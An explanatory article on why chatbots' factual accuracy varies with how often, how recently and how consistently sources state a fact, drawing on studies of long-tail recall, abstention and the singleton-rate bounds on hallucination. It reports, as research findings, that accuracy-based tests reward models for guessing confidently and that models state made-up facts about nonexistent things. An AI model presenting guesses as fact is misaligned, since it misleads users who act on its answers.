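# Why the reliability of AI answers depends on the question, and how systems could tell

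## How AI systems answer questions, and how reliability is measured

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions in ordinary prose. People now ask them many of the questions they once took to encyclopedias and search engines. ChatGPT alone has more than 900 million users a week, as Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) note in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*.

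The reliability of an AI system's answers depends heavily on the question. A current model almost never gets a national capital wrong, but it will often give the wrong year for the opening of a small provincial museum, in the same confident tone. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on 1,400 factual questions. The models gave wrong answers to fewer than 1% of the questions about capitals, but to as many as 37–47% of those about founding years. These rates don't describe any particular product, because the models ranged from tiny ones to some of the strongest on the market.

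Three things help predict whether an AI system will answer a question correctly: how often sources state the fact, how recently it became true, and whether credible sources disagree about it.

### What a model remembers and what it looks up

Every chatbot is built on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train the model by running it on an enormous amount of text and repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To write, the system picks a likely next token, adds it to the text, and repeats. Further training removes some of the model's errors and turns it into an assistant that answers questions.

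*Why language models hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) explains that nothing in the first stage marks a sentence as true or false. The model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. For example, it is hard to predict the word after "The capital of France is" without having stored "Paris" in some form. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn and apply to new sentences, but a founding year does not. Li calculates that picking the right year from about 500 plausible candidates takes about nine bits of information (2⁹ = 512), which the model has to store because it cannot work them out from anything else.

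Parametric memory is what a model can recall from its trained weights, also called parameters, without looking anything up. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, traces systematic testing of this memory to a study that gave models sentences with the last word missing, such as "Dante was born in", and checked how high the right word ranked. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) found that the strongest models' factual errors come mainly from failing to recall facts rather than failing to store them, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing from the weights.

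Most chatbots can also search. In retrieval, the system fetches documents, usually from the web, and gives them to the model along with the question. This adds text to the model's input without changing its weights. In one experiment in *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), the prompt contained an instruction to answer only from the documents provided, followed by the documents in no particular order, each with its date where the researchers knew it.

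Retrieval helps only if the system uses it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what the abbreviation "PGGB" stands for. All three gave wrong expansions, including "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Each chatbot either could not search the web or did not.

Parametric memory also has an end date. The training cutoff is the date the developer gives for the end of the model's training text, and the system has to search for anything later. A model's answers may show that its knowledge ends before that date, at a point researchers call the effective cutoff.

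### Right, wrong and no answer

When a factual question has a single right answer, an AI system can answer correctly, answer incorrectly, or abstain. Abstaining means declining to answer or saying "I don't know".

Many wrong answers are hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that the system presents as fact. When OpenAI asked a widely used chatbot for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the company's researchers, the chatbot gave three different dates, all wrong. A wrong answer can also be stale, meaning that it was once true, as when a chatbot names a coach whom the club dismissed last month.

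In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski (2026) asked models to list facts about 100 things that do not exist, including the "Valdora Strait" and Milan's flying public transport system. The only correct response was to abstain. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 made up facts for 22 of the 100, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 for 43, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout for 91.

The most common score, accuracy, is the share of all questions that the system answers correctly, so it treats a wrong answer and an abstention alike. OpenAI published results for two of its smaller models that show why this matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, but anyone who has to act on the answers would want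 gpt-5-thinking-mini, because when it did answer, it was right 46% of the time (22 out of 48), against 24% for o4-mini (24 out of 99).

Accuracy scores reward guessing because they deduct nothing for wrong answers. A model that does not know a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point if it names a date, and no chance if it abstains. Over thousands of such questions, guessing earns a few extra points.

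A model can also have low accuracy because it often declines to answer. On Li's questions, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 51.1%, while its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 72.6%. On one of the harder groups of questions, the newer model declined 85% of the time, compared with 15% for the older one. Li assumes that the newer model knows at least as much as the older one, and so attributes most of the difference in scores to its readiness to decline. This explanation is plausible, but the scores cannot confirm it.

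If accuracy is measured only on the questions a system attempts, a system could score 100% by answering one question correctly and declining the rest. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of tests of factual accuracy, therefore reports overall accuracy, accuracy on attempted questions and the share of questions not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), another such test, tells models beforehand that abstaining is better than being wrong. Researchers who study abstention usually report both coverage, the share of questions that a system answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers.

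To abstain when it should, a system needs an estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. Such estimates are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers with 80% confidence in each, it is well calibrated at that level if about 80 are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Kalai and colleagues compare calibration to weather forecasting, where it should rain on about 30% of the days forecast to have a 30% chance of rain.

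A model that is right 70% of the time and assigns 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't show which answers are wrong. That requires discrimination, the ability to assign higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

### Four sample questions

The following four questions separate the three properties about as well as ordinary questions can.

| Question | Do sources state the answer often? | Does the answer stay the same? | Do credible sources agree? |
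|---|---|---|---|
| What is the capital of a given country? | Yes | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes |
| In what year did a small provincial museum open? | No | Yes | Usually |
| Who is the current coach of a given football club? | Yes, for a well-known club | No | Yes, once the date is clear |
| Does moderate drinking harm the heart? | They discuss it constantly | It shifts as evidence comes in | No |

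The question about the capital is the baseline because it poses none of the difficulties that the others do. The museum question isolates frequency, since the founding year is an old and usually undisputed fact that few texts mention. The coach question isolates recency, since the sports pages name the coach of a well-known club every day, but last season's pages name someone else. The drinking question isolates disagreement, since a model's training data includes plenty of text about alcohol and the heart, but credible sources in it give incompatible answers.

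The drinking question is also hard to grade as right, wrong or no answer, because there is no agreed answer to compare a reply with. A flat "yes" or "no" would misreport the evidence. A good reply would explain what the sources disagree about.

### What an average hides

The invented figures below show how a system can score well overall but very poorly on one type of question. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, most of them easy. The table leaves out the drinking question because it has no agreed answer.

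| Type of question (invented numbers) | Questions | Right | Wrong | No answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like the capital | 800 | 784 | 12 | 4 | 98% |
| Like the coach | 100 | 60 | 35 | 5 | 60% |
| Like the museum | 100 | 30 | 60 | 10 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | 874 | 107 | 19 | 87.4% |

The model's overall accuracy is 87.4%, but it gets most of the museum questions wrong. Those questions make up a tenth of the test and produce more than half of the errors. If the same model were tested on 100 questions about capitals, 100 about coaches and 800 about museums, its accuracy would drop to 39.8%. Overall accuracy depends on the test's mix of questions as much as on the model, and a local historian and a schoolchild will have very different experiences of the same chatbot because they ask it different questions.

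Li sorted questions into seven tiers of obscurity. The strongest models available in the first half of 2026 averaged a little over 80% across the tiers, but only about 22–28% on the most obscure one. Part of this gap arises because Li assigned questions to tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them, so the last tier contains the questions those models failed. Even so, the gap shows that a model's 80% average is a poor guide to whether it will answer a particular question correctly.

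Test designers choose the mix of questions, and they can only measure what they think to ask, a problem that Giordano and Razniewski call availability bias. They also usually test the bare model through a programming interface, whereas the public uses the finished chatbot. Wang and colleagues put identical questions to versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the programming interface and the chatbot. They switched web search off where possible and otherwise told the model not to use it. The chatbots scored 3.4 percentage points lower on average than the bare models. With search on, the gap could be larger, and either one could score higher.

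### Why the three properties are hard to separate

Recent facts also tend to be rare in the training text. Far more will have been written about a coach who held the post for six years than about a successor who has held it for six months, even if both were appointed before the training cutoff. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested models on 18 recurring facts, such as the host city of the most recent Summer Olympics. The models' answers implied a current year that was much too early and varied from one fact to the next, probably partly because recent facts are rarer.

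*When Trivia Is Not Trivial* (2026) found a milder version with French quiz questions: models did worse on the 2000s to the 2020s than on earlier history. Most of those years lie before the models' training cutoffs, so missing text cannot be the whole explanation. The study suggests that encyclopedias and teaching materials repeat older facts more often. However, models do not always do better on older subjects. In Li's data, they did best on institutions and places founded between 1900 and 1950, with an average success rate of 40%, compared with 26% for those founded since 2000 and 25% for those founded before 1800. The oldest have left few digital records and the newest have not yet built up many, which again suggests that how often a subject appears in text matters.

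Disagreement between sources overlaps with both of the other properties. A program that only compares web pages cannot distinguish two pages that name different coaches from two that disagree about alcohol. Dates settle who the coach is but not the question about drinking, although newer evidence may shift the balance. Sources can also disagree about rare facts, if only because few people check them. When Li compared obscure founding years in Wikidata, a large public database, with other web sources, about one in twenty failed the check. For one medical college, Wikidata gave 2015 and Wikipedia gave 2017. A model that answers 2017 would be marked wrong if the answer key came from Wikidata, but it may be right.

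To measure the effect of recency alone, a study must keep other factors constant. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, did this by asking the same few kinds of question about different months between 1999 and 2026: the US inflation rate, a company's share price, and the Federal Reserve's decision on interest rates. They also accounted for questions that a model could answer correctly without remembering the fact. For 47% of the numerical facts, repeating the previous month's value was enough, so they left those out of the measure of knowledge. For the interest-rate decisions, where "unchanged" was correct in 78% of months, they gave rises, cuts and unchanged rates equal weight.

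*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method with 9,000 multiple-choice questions on finance. Each month from January 2023 to September 2026 has 200 questions, divided among four subject areas in the same proportions, so a fall in accuracy for later months cannot be due to a change in the mix of subjects.

These designs hold the kind of fact constant, but they cannot control how often people have repeated it. By the time a developer gathers the training text, writers have had much longer to quote an old inflation figure than a new one, so a decline in accuracy towards the present may still be partly due to newer figures appearing less often in the text.

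## How often a fact appears in the training text

The frequency of a fact is the number of documents in a model's training text that state it. A fact can be rare even when its subject is popular. For example, thousands of pages may mention a famous bridge while only a handful give the year it opened.

Researchers can seldom count directly how often a fact appears in the training text. Most developers keep that text secret, and even when it is available, a program cannot easily distinguish pages that state the fact from pages that only mention the same names. Studies therefore use proxies that are easier to count and should roughly track the fact's frequency.

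| Proxy | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Joint mentions | Training documents that mention both the subject of the question and the answer | Requires the training text, and many of the documents do not state the fact |
| Wikipedia page views | Visits to the subject's page | Measures readers' interest, not the amount of text |
| Language editions | Wikipedias in different languages that have a page on the subject | A page counts even if it is only a few lines long |
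| Wikidata statements | Entries about the subject in the Wikidata database | Depends on how thoroughly editors have filled in the database |

Only joint mentions concern the fact itself. The other three measure the popularity of its subject.

### Counting documents

The most direct evidence comes from older models whose developers published the training text. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a program to identify the people, places and things mentioned in 2.1 terabytes of such text. They then took quiz questions and questions that people had typed into a search engine, and for each one counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about the poet's birthplace.

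The count of relevant documents is rough. When the researchers read one document for each of 300 questions, 33% of the documents contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant. Accuracy still clearly rose with the count. BLOOM-176B, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of the quiz questions correctly when the count was about 10 and more than 55% when it was about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for every tenfold increase.

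Simpler counts predicted accuracy less well. Across all questions, accuracy also rose with the number of documents that mentioned only the subject, or only the answer. But among questions where fewer than five documents mentioned both, neither count was related to accuracy. A famous subject seems to help only because more documents state facts about it.

Kandpal and colleagues tested whether questions about rare facts are simply harder by measuring how well people answered the search questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest joint mentions, so those questions were not harder to understand.

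The researchers also tested whether the relevant documents caused the better answers. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 quiz questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. Both models did badly on questions that originally had few, and the deletion made little difference to those results. The deletion removed about 30% of the text, so the second model also had less training and was slightly weaker overall, which may account for a small part of the drop.

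Models became far more accurate, especially on rare facts, when the prompt included the Wikipedia passage containing the answer. Their accuracy then even declined slightly as facts became more common, as it had for people. Models given three paragraphs from an ordinary keyword search were also more accurate than models relying on memory alone, at every level of frequency. The search was slightly worse at finding the right paragraph for rare facts, so accuracy still depended on how common a fact was, but less than it did without retrieval.

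Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that, without retrieval, a BLOOM model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters, several million times its actual size, to match people on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. They also compared five text collections gathered separately by different teams and found that facts that were rare in one were nearly always rare in the others, so adding more sources of text did not look promising either.

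Later studies had no access to the training text. In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead measured each subject's popularity by votes, views or the number of recorded facts, and tested GPT-4 on about 18,000 questions. They ranked the subjects and split the ranking into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. GPT-4 answered 40.3% of questions correctly in the most popular group, 33.4% in the middle one and 19.0% in the least popular. The groups were extremely unequal in size. In the film database IMDb, the top two groups together held fewer than 5,000 of about 7.5 million titles, so nearly every title was in the group on which GPT-4 did worst.

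### Obscure facts and newer models

Models have improved enormously since then at reasoning and programming, but much less at recalling obscure facts. Li measured this with 93 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and whose size is therefore public. They ranged from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. If A is a model's average accuracy over the seven tiers of obscurity, in percentage points, and N is its number of parameters, the results lie close to a straight line:

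A = 15.9 × log₁₀(N) + a constant

Each tenfold increase in size adds about 16 points to accuracy, and each doubling adds about 5. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models. For models that use only a fraction of their weights for each token, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number used per token. This would be expected if the facts are spread across all the weights.

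How much a larger model helps depends on how obscure the question is. A tenfold increase in size adds about 7 points on the easiest tier, where small models already do well, about 30 on the fourth and only about 2 on the seventh. These figures alone do not show that frequency is the cause, because Li's tiers are based on which questions the reference models could answer, not on how often each fact is mentioned.

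Newer models are not noticeably more accurate on factual questions than older models of the same size. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions that rewards reasoning, the gain at a fixed size was about 2 points a month. Li's margin of error allows for an improvement of up to 4 points a year in factual recall, which would still be slow. Letting a model reason before it answers also helped little, adding 2.3 points on average across 30 pairs of models and nothing on the most obscure tier. A small new model may therefore solve problems that a much larger old model could not, and still fail to recall an obscure fact such as when a museum opened.

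Braslavski, Iarosh and colleagues (2026) looked at longer answers in *The Chronicles of RIDIC*. They had GPT-5 write texts on 3,000 rivers, natural disasters and car models, then used a smaller model to split each text into about 25 to 30 claims and check them against the subject's Wikipedia page. They formed three groups by English page views, again with a third of the total in each. The table gives the percentage of GPT-5's claims in English that the page supported.

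| Subject | Popular | Middle | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivers | 74 | 63 | 50 |
| Natural disasters | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Car models | 77 | 72 | 63 |

An unsupported claim may still be true. For example, GPT-5 wrote that Tropical Storm Edouard brought heavy rainfall. The storm's own Wikipedia page did not confirm this, but other Wikipedia pages did. Obscure subjects tend to have shorter pages, so the method could make GPT-5 look less accurate on them than it is. When the researchers added the results of a Wikipedia search to the evidence, the gap between popular and obscure subjects shrank from 24 points to 13 for rivers, from 25 to 14 for disasters and from 14 to 8 for cars.

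Short pages are probably not the main reason for the original gap, though. If they were, the extra evidence should have raised the scores for obscure subjects. For rivers it did, but only from 50 to 53, and for disasters and cars the scores fell slightly. The gap shrank mainly because the scores for popular subjects dropped, for cars from 77 to 67. The checking model read only the five best-matching paragraphs for each claim, so paragraphs from the additional pages may have displaced more useful ones.

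River lengths provide a check that does not depend on how long a page is. Braslavski and colleagues compared the lengths in GPT-5's texts with those in Wikidata. The typical error (root mean square) was 51 km for popular rivers and 99 km for obscure ones, although obscure rivers are generally shorter. Wikidata also contains mistakes. For example, it lists the Chicago River as 1.6 miles long, while Wikipedia gives 156 miles.

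GPT-5 dates from 2025, and some later models score considerably higher. On Li's second most obscure tier, GPT-5 scored 43.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%. Model size may explain the difference, but OpenAI does not disclose it.

### Which proxy works best

Li compared two proxies on questions about universities, journals, museums, bridges, sports clubs and places. The number of language editions had a correlation of 0.50 with the share of models that answered correctly, explaining about 25% of the variation. English page views had a correlation of 0.77, explaining about 60%, and once Li took them into account, the number of language editions added nothing. Li had page views for only 78 of the 557 questions, so the size of their advantage is uncertain. An advantage is plausible, because a subject can have short pages in thirty languages without anyone writing much about it in English, the language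 that dominates most training text.

The choice of proxy can also change which subjects count as obscure. Braslavski and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.6 between English and Chinese page views for rivers and for cars, but only 0.16 for natural disasters. An earthquake that is obscure to readers of English may be famous in China. Sorting disasters by Chinese page views instead of English ones would therefore put many of them in different groups.

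Even a good measure of a subject's popularity doesn't capture differences between facts about that subject. Li compared questions asking for a name with questions asking for a founding year. For subjects with pages in one to five language editions, models got 30% of names and 26% of years right. For subjects with six to 15 editions, they got 61% and 53% right, and for those with 16 or more, 73% and 47%. The last group contained only 39 questions, so the fall in accuracy on years may be chance. Still, fame helped much more with names than with years.

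Accuracy also depends on the kind of institution. After adjusting for language editions, Li found that models did 20 points better than expected on the founding years of academic journals, but 10 points worse on museums, 14 worse on sports clubs and 31 worse on towns and other places. Li's explanation is that scholarly references repeat journals' names alongside dates, whereas a town's founding date usually appears in the history section of its own page and is left out of the many texts about its weather, transport or sports teams.

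Li's models almost never got capitals wrong, but they often got founding years wrong. Texts state capitals far more often than founding years, but capitals also have fewer plausible alternatives. Only a few cities in a country could pass for its capital, while almost any year from the last few centuries is a plausible founding year. The contrast therefore overstates the effect of frequency alone.

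Shared names cause a further problem, because a mention helps only if it refers to the right subject. In Li's questions about computer scientists, models recognised 45% of those with distinctive names but only 23% of those with common East Asian names, after adjusting for citation counts. Places share names too. English Wikipedia has eight Colorado Rivers, as Braslavski's team points out, and many small towns have a museum called simply the town museum.

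### When popularity does not predict errors

Some results appear to contradict the pattern. Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list as many facts as they could about 600 subjects, divided into three groups by how many Wikidata statements each subject had. They measured precision, the share of a model's statements that were supported by a collection of reference texts, and recall, the share of the facts in those texts that the model listed.

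| Wikidata statements | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | DeepSeek V3.2 precision | DeepSeek V3.2 recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | 69% | 34% | 37% | 35% |
| 20 to 49 | 64% | 34% | 43% | 37% |
| 50 or more | 62% | 47% | 48% | 47% |

DeepSeek V3.2 did better on popular subjects by both measures, as expected. GPT-5.4 covered more of the facts about popular subjects, but a smaller share of its statements about them had support. Llama 4 Scout covered about 9% of the facts in every group, and the share of its statements that had support hardly changed.

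GPT-5.4's falling precision is probably related to how many facts it listed. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects, as few as five or ten for less popular ones, and an empty list for subjects unfamiliar to the model. A long list about a famous person has to include minor details, which are rare facts about a popular subject. In another experiment in the study, asking for longer lists lowered GPT-5.4's precision from 66% to between 52% and 55%.

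There are also reasons to be cautious about the fall. The researchers checked 500 statements per group, and a seven-point difference between samples of that size is only slightly more than chance could produce. The least popular group was not very obscure either, since every subject had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters. Still, the result is a reason not to treat everything a chatbot writes about a famous subject as equally safe.

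Models could also give wrong answers by favouring familiar names over correct ones. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, tested this with 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gave a description that fitted both scientists, then a fact that ruled one of them out. In one question, the description fitted both Albert Einstein and the physicist Edward Witten, but the added fact was that the person had never received the Nobel Prize in Physics, so the correct answer was Witten. Without web search, models chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and how much it reasoned first.

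Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, in all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. This is the opposite of what we would expect if familiar names attracted wrong answers. GPT-5.2 with high reasoning chose wrongly in 8.2% of these cases and in 13.5% of the others. The researchers measured fame using page views, page length and external links, and did not measure how often the training text stated each fact.

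This result is evidence against a simple preference for famous names, but it is consistent with an effect of frequency on recall. To reject Einstein, a model has to recall that he won the prize, and more texts state such facts about famous people. The study provides some support for this explanation. Hu and colleagues also asked about each scientist separately, for example whether Einstein had received the Nobel Prize in Physics. When GPT-5.2 got only one of the two facts right, it chose the wrong scientist 46% of the time if it had missed the fact that ruled that scientist out, and 32% of the time if it had missed the other fact.

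In many of the wrong choices, the model had answered both separate questions correctly. These cases made up between 36% and 80% of the wrong choices, depending on the model and setting, and 53% for GPT-5.2 with high reasoning. Some of those correct answers may have been lucky, since the separate questions allowed only yes or no. But luck probably doesn't explain all of them, because when the researchers put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight combinations made no errors and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

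GPT-5.2 still did much better when it had both facts, choosing wrongly in 6% of cases, compared with 37% when it lacked at least one. The researchers picked the pairs to be confusing, so the share of errors on facts a model has is likely to be lower for a plain question about a single fact. But a model can still give a wrong answer when a question requires it to combine or compare facts, even if texts state each of them often.

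### What frequency can predict

How often a fact appears in the training text is a good guide to whether a model can recall it without looking it up, but a much poorer guide to whether the model will give a wrong answer, because a model that lacks the fact can also decline. In Sun and colleagues' test, GPT-4 answered 23% of questions wrongly in the most popular of three groups and 16% in the least popular. The prompt allowed it to reply "unsure", and the share of questions it left unanswered rose from 36% to 65%. Among the questions it did attempt, the error rate rose from 37% to 46%, so it had not become more reliable. Llama 2 declined 54% to 55% of the questions in each group, so as it got fewer right, its share of wrong answers rose from 30% of questions in the most popular group to 39% in the least popular.

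Models can differ enormously in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining. For each model, Li set aside the questions it answered correctly in the three most obscure tiers. On the rest, GPT-4.1 gave a wrong answer 98% to 99% of the time. The small versions of GPT-5 did so only 3% to 4% of the time and otherwise declined. A user who knows that a fact is rare therefore also needs to know how the model behaves when it lacks an answer.

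Users cannot count training documents, but they can often judge how many texts are likely to state a particular fact. Atlases, news reports and schoolbooks often name a country's capital. The founding year of a small provincial museum may appear only on the museum's website and in a local history or two. Hundreds of visitors may have reviewed the museum online, but few will have mentioned the year it opened.

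## Why rarely stated facts are answered wrongly

Two causes explain much of why models are less reliable on rarely stated facts. First, no training text contains every fact, and a model that learns to imitate the text will fill the gaps with plausible guesses. Second, a model can store only a limited number of facts and loses many of those in its training text.

Kalai and colleagues gave the statistical explanation by proving a lower limit on a model's error rate after pretraining, the first stage of training.

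### From producing answers to judging them

The proof compares producing statements, as a language model does, with the apparently easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Kalai and colleagues show that any language model can also be used as a judge, so if it judges badly, it must also produce errors.

They divide all plausible statements into a set of valid ones, V, and a set of errors, E. The judge faces a mixture. Half of it comes from the training text, which they assume to be free of errors, and half consists of errors picked at random from E. To use a model as the judge, they look up the probability it gives to a statement, and count the statement as accepted if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Theorem 1 is then:

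error rate ≥ 2 × misjudgement rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misjudgement rate is the share of the mixture that the model judges wrongly. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and their share of the training distribution.

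The factor of 2 arises because errors make up only half of the mixture. The model gives each error it wrongly accepts a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice that error's 1/(2|E|) share of the mixture. Valid statements that the model wrongly rejects also lead to errors. A calibrated model gives the rejected statements the right total probability, but very little of it goes to the valid ones, so the rest goes to false ones.

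Suppose, for example, that the only possible statements are the 365 dates on which someone could have been born, and the model has never seen the right one. If it spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model rejects them all as false. This is wrong only for the true date, but that date makes up half the mixture, so the misjudgement rate is 1/2. The theorem then gives an error rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

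### The singleton rate

Kalai and colleagues use a simplified world of arbitrary facts to get from one birthday to an overall error rate. Each question has one correct answer, drawn at random from a list of candidates, and no answer gives a clue to any other. Some questions come up more often than others. Each training example pairs a question with either its correct answer or "I don't know".

If the training text never answers a question, the correct answer cannot have influenced the model. The proof can therefore treat the answer as drawn at random after training, so every candidate has the same chance of being right, whatever the model has learned.

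How often such questions come up can be estimated with a method that Alan Turing devised and the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the share of facts missing from a text, even though nobody can count them. Suppose a naturalist catches 1,000 butterflies, and 50 of them are each the only one of their species in the catch. The chance that the next butterfly belongs to a species not yet in the catch, called the missing mass, is then about 50 in 1,000, or 5%.

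The singleton rate applies the same idea to facts. It is the share of training examples that answer a question answered nowhere else in the training text, and it estimates how often a question will have an answer that the training text lacks. The rate counts examples rather than distinct facts. If 100 examples give 20 people's birthdays once each and ten people's birthdays eight times each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 30 birthdays appear only once.

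The theorem uses singletons only to estimate how much is missing from the training data. It does not require the model to make errors on them, because a model may well remember a fact it has seen once.

Theorem 3 sets a lower bound on the error rate of any model trained on N examples. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to each question. The proof in the paper's supplement has 6 ln(300N)/√N for the third term, which Kalai and colleagues round up slightly.

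The second half of the theorem is an upper bound. A calibrated model exists (δ = 0) for which, again with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(|E| + 1) + 13/√N

This model memorises every answer in the training text and guesses evenly among the candidates when the text doesn't contain the answer. Because such a model can exist, nobody could prove a much higher minimum error rate for calibrated models, although real models can do worse.

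Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The full formula gives a somewhat lower minimum, depending on the number of examples.

| Percentage points | 1 million examples | 100 million examples |
|---|---|---|
| Singleton rate | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Correction for 364 wrong dates | −0.5 | −0.5 |
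| Correction for sample size | −11.8 | −1.5 |
| Lower bound, before subtracting δ | 7.7 | 18.0 |
| Upper bound for the best calibrated model | 21.2 | 20.1 |

With 100 million examples, the summary is nearly right, but with a million, the guaranteed minimum is less than half the summary's figure. Below about 330,000 examples, the corrections exceed 20 points and the lower bound is useless. The corrections are probably negligible for the whole training text of a modern model, but they could matter a great deal for a narrow class of facts, such as the founding years of museums.

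Theorem 3 extends a similar limit that Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for models that write without a prompt and cannot abstain. In their example of everyday posts about who ate what, where and why, if half of the posts appear only once in the training text, a calibrated model can be expected to make up about half of those it writes. More training text may not help, because in many skewed distributions the share of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows.

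### Do the premises hold?

Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no errors. Real training text does, but the assumption makes their result stronger, because they wanted to show that a model would make errors even if all its training text were true. Mistakes in real text should add to the model's errors.

The assumption that facts follow no pattern fits birthdays better than founding years, because a model might infer from a museum's name and country that it opened in the late nineteenth century. This would improve its guesses, but a model that can narrow the choice to 50 equally likely years will still get the exact year wrong 98% of the time.

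The theorem also assumes that users ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues admit that this is unrealistic and expect even higher error rates without the assumption. That seems right for someone researching obscure museums, but people who mostly ask about famous subjects should see fewer errors than the singleton rate implies.

Calibration is the most scrutinized premise. There is good reason to expect δ to be small after pretraining. Suppose the statements that a model accepts make up 30% of the text, but the model gives them a total probability of 40%. Scaling those probabilities down would improve its predictions, so training should lower them. OpenAI found some evidence of this in GPT-4, which was well calibrated on a multiple-choice exam after pretraining and less so after the later stages of training. But the exam only tested choosing between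 given options, while the theorem covers writing freely.

Giving up calibration would not necessarily prevent errors. A model that answers 1 January for every unknown birthday is badly miscalibrated. For a single person born on another day, δ is 1 and the lower bound in Theorem 1 falls to zero, but the model is still wrong. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, prove a more general version of this in Kalai and Vempala's framework. They define innovation as the probability that a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If true statements are rare among all possible ones, and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, then a model that innovates will hallucinate with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated. The assumption that unseen statements are equally likely to be true rules out inference, so the result does not apply to new statements that a model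 can work out from what it knows.

### Why these errors are avoidable

None of these results makes hallucination inevitable. In a 2025 version of the Nature paper, OpenAI gives two examples of models that never err. One always replies "I don't know", and the other only repeats passages from an error-free training text. The bound does not force either model to err, because both are very bad at pretraining's task of matching the whole distribution of text.

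Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem, and Theorem 3 already covers text that includes such answers. A calibrated model answers a question with "I don't know" as often as that answer appears in the text. How often it appears depends on what the writers knew, which may be more than the model has learned. If most texts that mention someone's birthday give the date, the model will usually give a date too.

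Later training can teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer. This makes its output less like the training text, and so less calibrated in the theorem's sense, but its stated confidence in the answers it does give can remain just as accurate. Kalai and colleagues argue that errors persist after later training largely because most tests reward guessing.

### A test and an awkward case

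Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether hallucination rises with the singleton rate. They first trained bigram models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records and varied how often records repeated. Each record listed two actors, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. This share rose only half as fast as the singleton rate, but the result is compatible with the lower bound because miscalibration also rose.

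They then fine-tuned four small language models, of the older T5 and GPT-2 types, on invented biographies with singleton rates between 15.5% and 99.8%. Again, lower singleton rates led to fewer hallucinations. But they kept the number of training examples fixed, so a lower singleton rate also meant fewer different biographies and more repetitions of each. A model with limited storage would improve from this too, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

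Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating a random 5% of the examples ten times towards the end of training. In the smallest model, hallucination fell by about 40%, while accuracy on direct questions stayed roughly the same. The model seems to have written more often about the people it could already describe most accurately, without becoming more accurate about the others. That would not help a user who asks about a particular museum. In the GPT-2 models, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

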